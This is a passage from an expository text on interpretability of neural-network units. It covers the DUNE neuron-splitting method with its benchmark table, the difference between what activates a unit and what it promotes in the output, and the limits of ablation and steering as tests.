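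Wheels now rank first on subunit 2, so an ordinary display of its top images would show them. The two subunits' values always add up to the original unit's value before the nonlinear function, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. But the method can separate wheels from snouts only if the images it uses include wheels. If it used only the top ten images, it would find a single cluster of snouts.

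Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the final layer of the image model DINOv2. The table shows four of their measures, and higher is better for each. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are in the model's own representation. The simulation score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activations over the whole dataset. Accuracy and recovered variance measure how much information the new units preserve.

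| Units | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy (%) | Variance recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| PCA | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

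DUNE had the highest coherence and simulation scores without losing any accuracy. When three vision-language models judged the top images instead, semi-NMF, a relative of NMF that allows some negative values, came first and DUNE second. The coherence score could overstate DUNE's advantage, because the model can represent images similarly even when they look different to people.

Principal components scored lower than neurons on coherence but higher on simulation, and the vision-language models also ranked them higher. The components lost information only because Bağcı and colleagues used a quarter as many components as there were neurons, which scored best of the three sizes they tried.

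DUNE's subunits also allowed more precise edits. In an image-captioning model, Bağcı and colleagues found the subunits that contributed most to answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and suppressed them. At several levels of success in removing the cake from the caption, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other objects than suppressing neurons or autoencoder units. A drawback is that the subunits are not sparse, and many take negative values. Because the method splits each neuron separately, subunits from different neurons can also duplicate one another.

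### A separate meaning or a facet

DUNE assumes that inputs represent different concepts if they activate a unit through different earlier units. Shopfronts and vegetables probably activate a "grocery store" unit through different earlier units, so DUNE could split that unit in two. The split is useful for someone who wants to know how the network recognises grocery stores. But it would be wrong to call the unit polysemantic, because "grocery store" describes both groups and correctly excludes other shopfronts.

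A neuron's description can also depend on the level of detail, and neither the broader nor the finer level is more correct. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes the same neuron both by the kinds of bird that activate it and by the parts of a bird that activate it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the image patches that activate a neuron most, and labels one neuron with details such as "short dense coat" where other methods give only "dog".

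A practical test is to look for inputs between the groups. If front and side photographs of a dog's face form two clusters, three-quarter views should also activate the unit, which would make the clusters facets of one meaning. For another ResNet-50 neuron, Oikarinen and Weng found different kinds of birds in different parts of its activation range and called the neuron mostly monosemantic. They described the snow-and-dogs neuron as having two distinct roles, but that conclusion is less certain because people often photograph huskies in snow. Photographs of dogs on grass and of snow without dogs would help show whether either one activates the neuron on its own.

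If a snout and a wheel both give a unit an activation of 4, the network's later layers receive the same number and cannot distinguish the two from this unit alone. Whether the network treats the two groups of inputs as different things therefore depends on which other units it combines with this one, and clustering the inputs cannot reveal that.

### Response without role

A unit's *response* is what makes it active, and its *role* is what its activation changes in the output. Some units have no effect on the output, and others promote something their top inputs don't suggest. For example, one unit in *Circuit Insights* was active on words such as "on" but mainly promoted phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

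The two standard tests are *ablation*, which switches the unit off, and *steering*, which turns it up by adding a multiple of its direction to the layer's activations. Ablation shows whether the output depends on the unit for inputs that normally activate it. Steering can show what the unit promotes even on inputs that leave it at zero, but a large addition can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Bricken and colleagues steered their model by giving it the numbers from 1 to 10 and holding the Arabic-script unit at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that matched their interpretation of the unit.

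For many units, the inputs that activate them suggest a different description from the outputs they promote. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a unit that was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words to do with war. Someone who saw only its inputs would call it a business unit and miss the connection to war. The unit probably helps the model to write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

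Researchers compared two kinds of description for 100 autoencoder units from Gemma 2, a language model from Google. One description came from the inputs that activated the unit most. The other came from the tokens that the unit's direction most promotes or suppresses, which can be calculated with a single matrix multiplication. They judged the descriptions similar for 41 units. For 23, each description captured a different part of what the unit did, such as business and war. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear connection.

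Gur-Arieh and colleagues included only units whose input and output descriptions had each passed a test, but the tests were lenient. An input description passed if texts written to match it activated the unit more on average than neutral texts did. An output description passed if a language model could tell which of three sets of generated text came from steering that unit, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Some of the 13 mismatches may therefore come from poor descriptions that passed by luck.

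Descriptions based on top inputs were worse at predicting the effect of steering than descriptions based on outputs. In Gemma's residual stream, the language model picked the right set 49% of the time with input descriptions and 57% with output descriptions. Input descriptions were generally better at predicting what activates a unit. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved both kinds of prediction.

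Researchers can also use a unit's effect on the output to find inputs for units that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 units that Neuronpedia's data had not activated and built prompts from the tokens that each unit promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the units in the residual stream and 9% of those in another type of layer. In most cases, the successful prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, so these activations don't show that the units matter in normal use.

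In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored units on both their inputs and their effect on the model's output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a unit's direction most promotes. The *input score* is the share of the unit's most activating tokens that are on this list, and the *output score* measures how much steering raises the probability of a token on the list. One unit was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another unit had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

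Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the early layers, and output scores in the late ones. The definition of the input score partly explains this. A unit that is active on "curly" and predicts "hair" has a clear response, but its input score is zero because it doesn't promote the token "curly". A low input score is therefore weak evidence that a unit's top inputs are hard to interpret, but it shows that those inputs are a poor guide to what the unit promotes.

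The output score was the more useful of the two for steering a model. Arad and colleagues report that discarding units with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on a standard benchmark, but this compares their results with another team's published scores. When they ran the benchmark themselves, filtering raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Prompting the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the units whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

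Interventions can also mislead. Switching off a unit that the network normally uses may change nothing if another unit carries the same information. A large effect isn't conclusive either. In some language models, a few huge activations dominate the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the autoencoder units with the largest ablation effects often only help to rebuild this component, and that these units differ from one training run to the next. Switching off such a unit could damage the output whatever the text is about, so a researcher should also measure the effect on unrelated inputs, as Bau and colleagues did for the ski-resort units.
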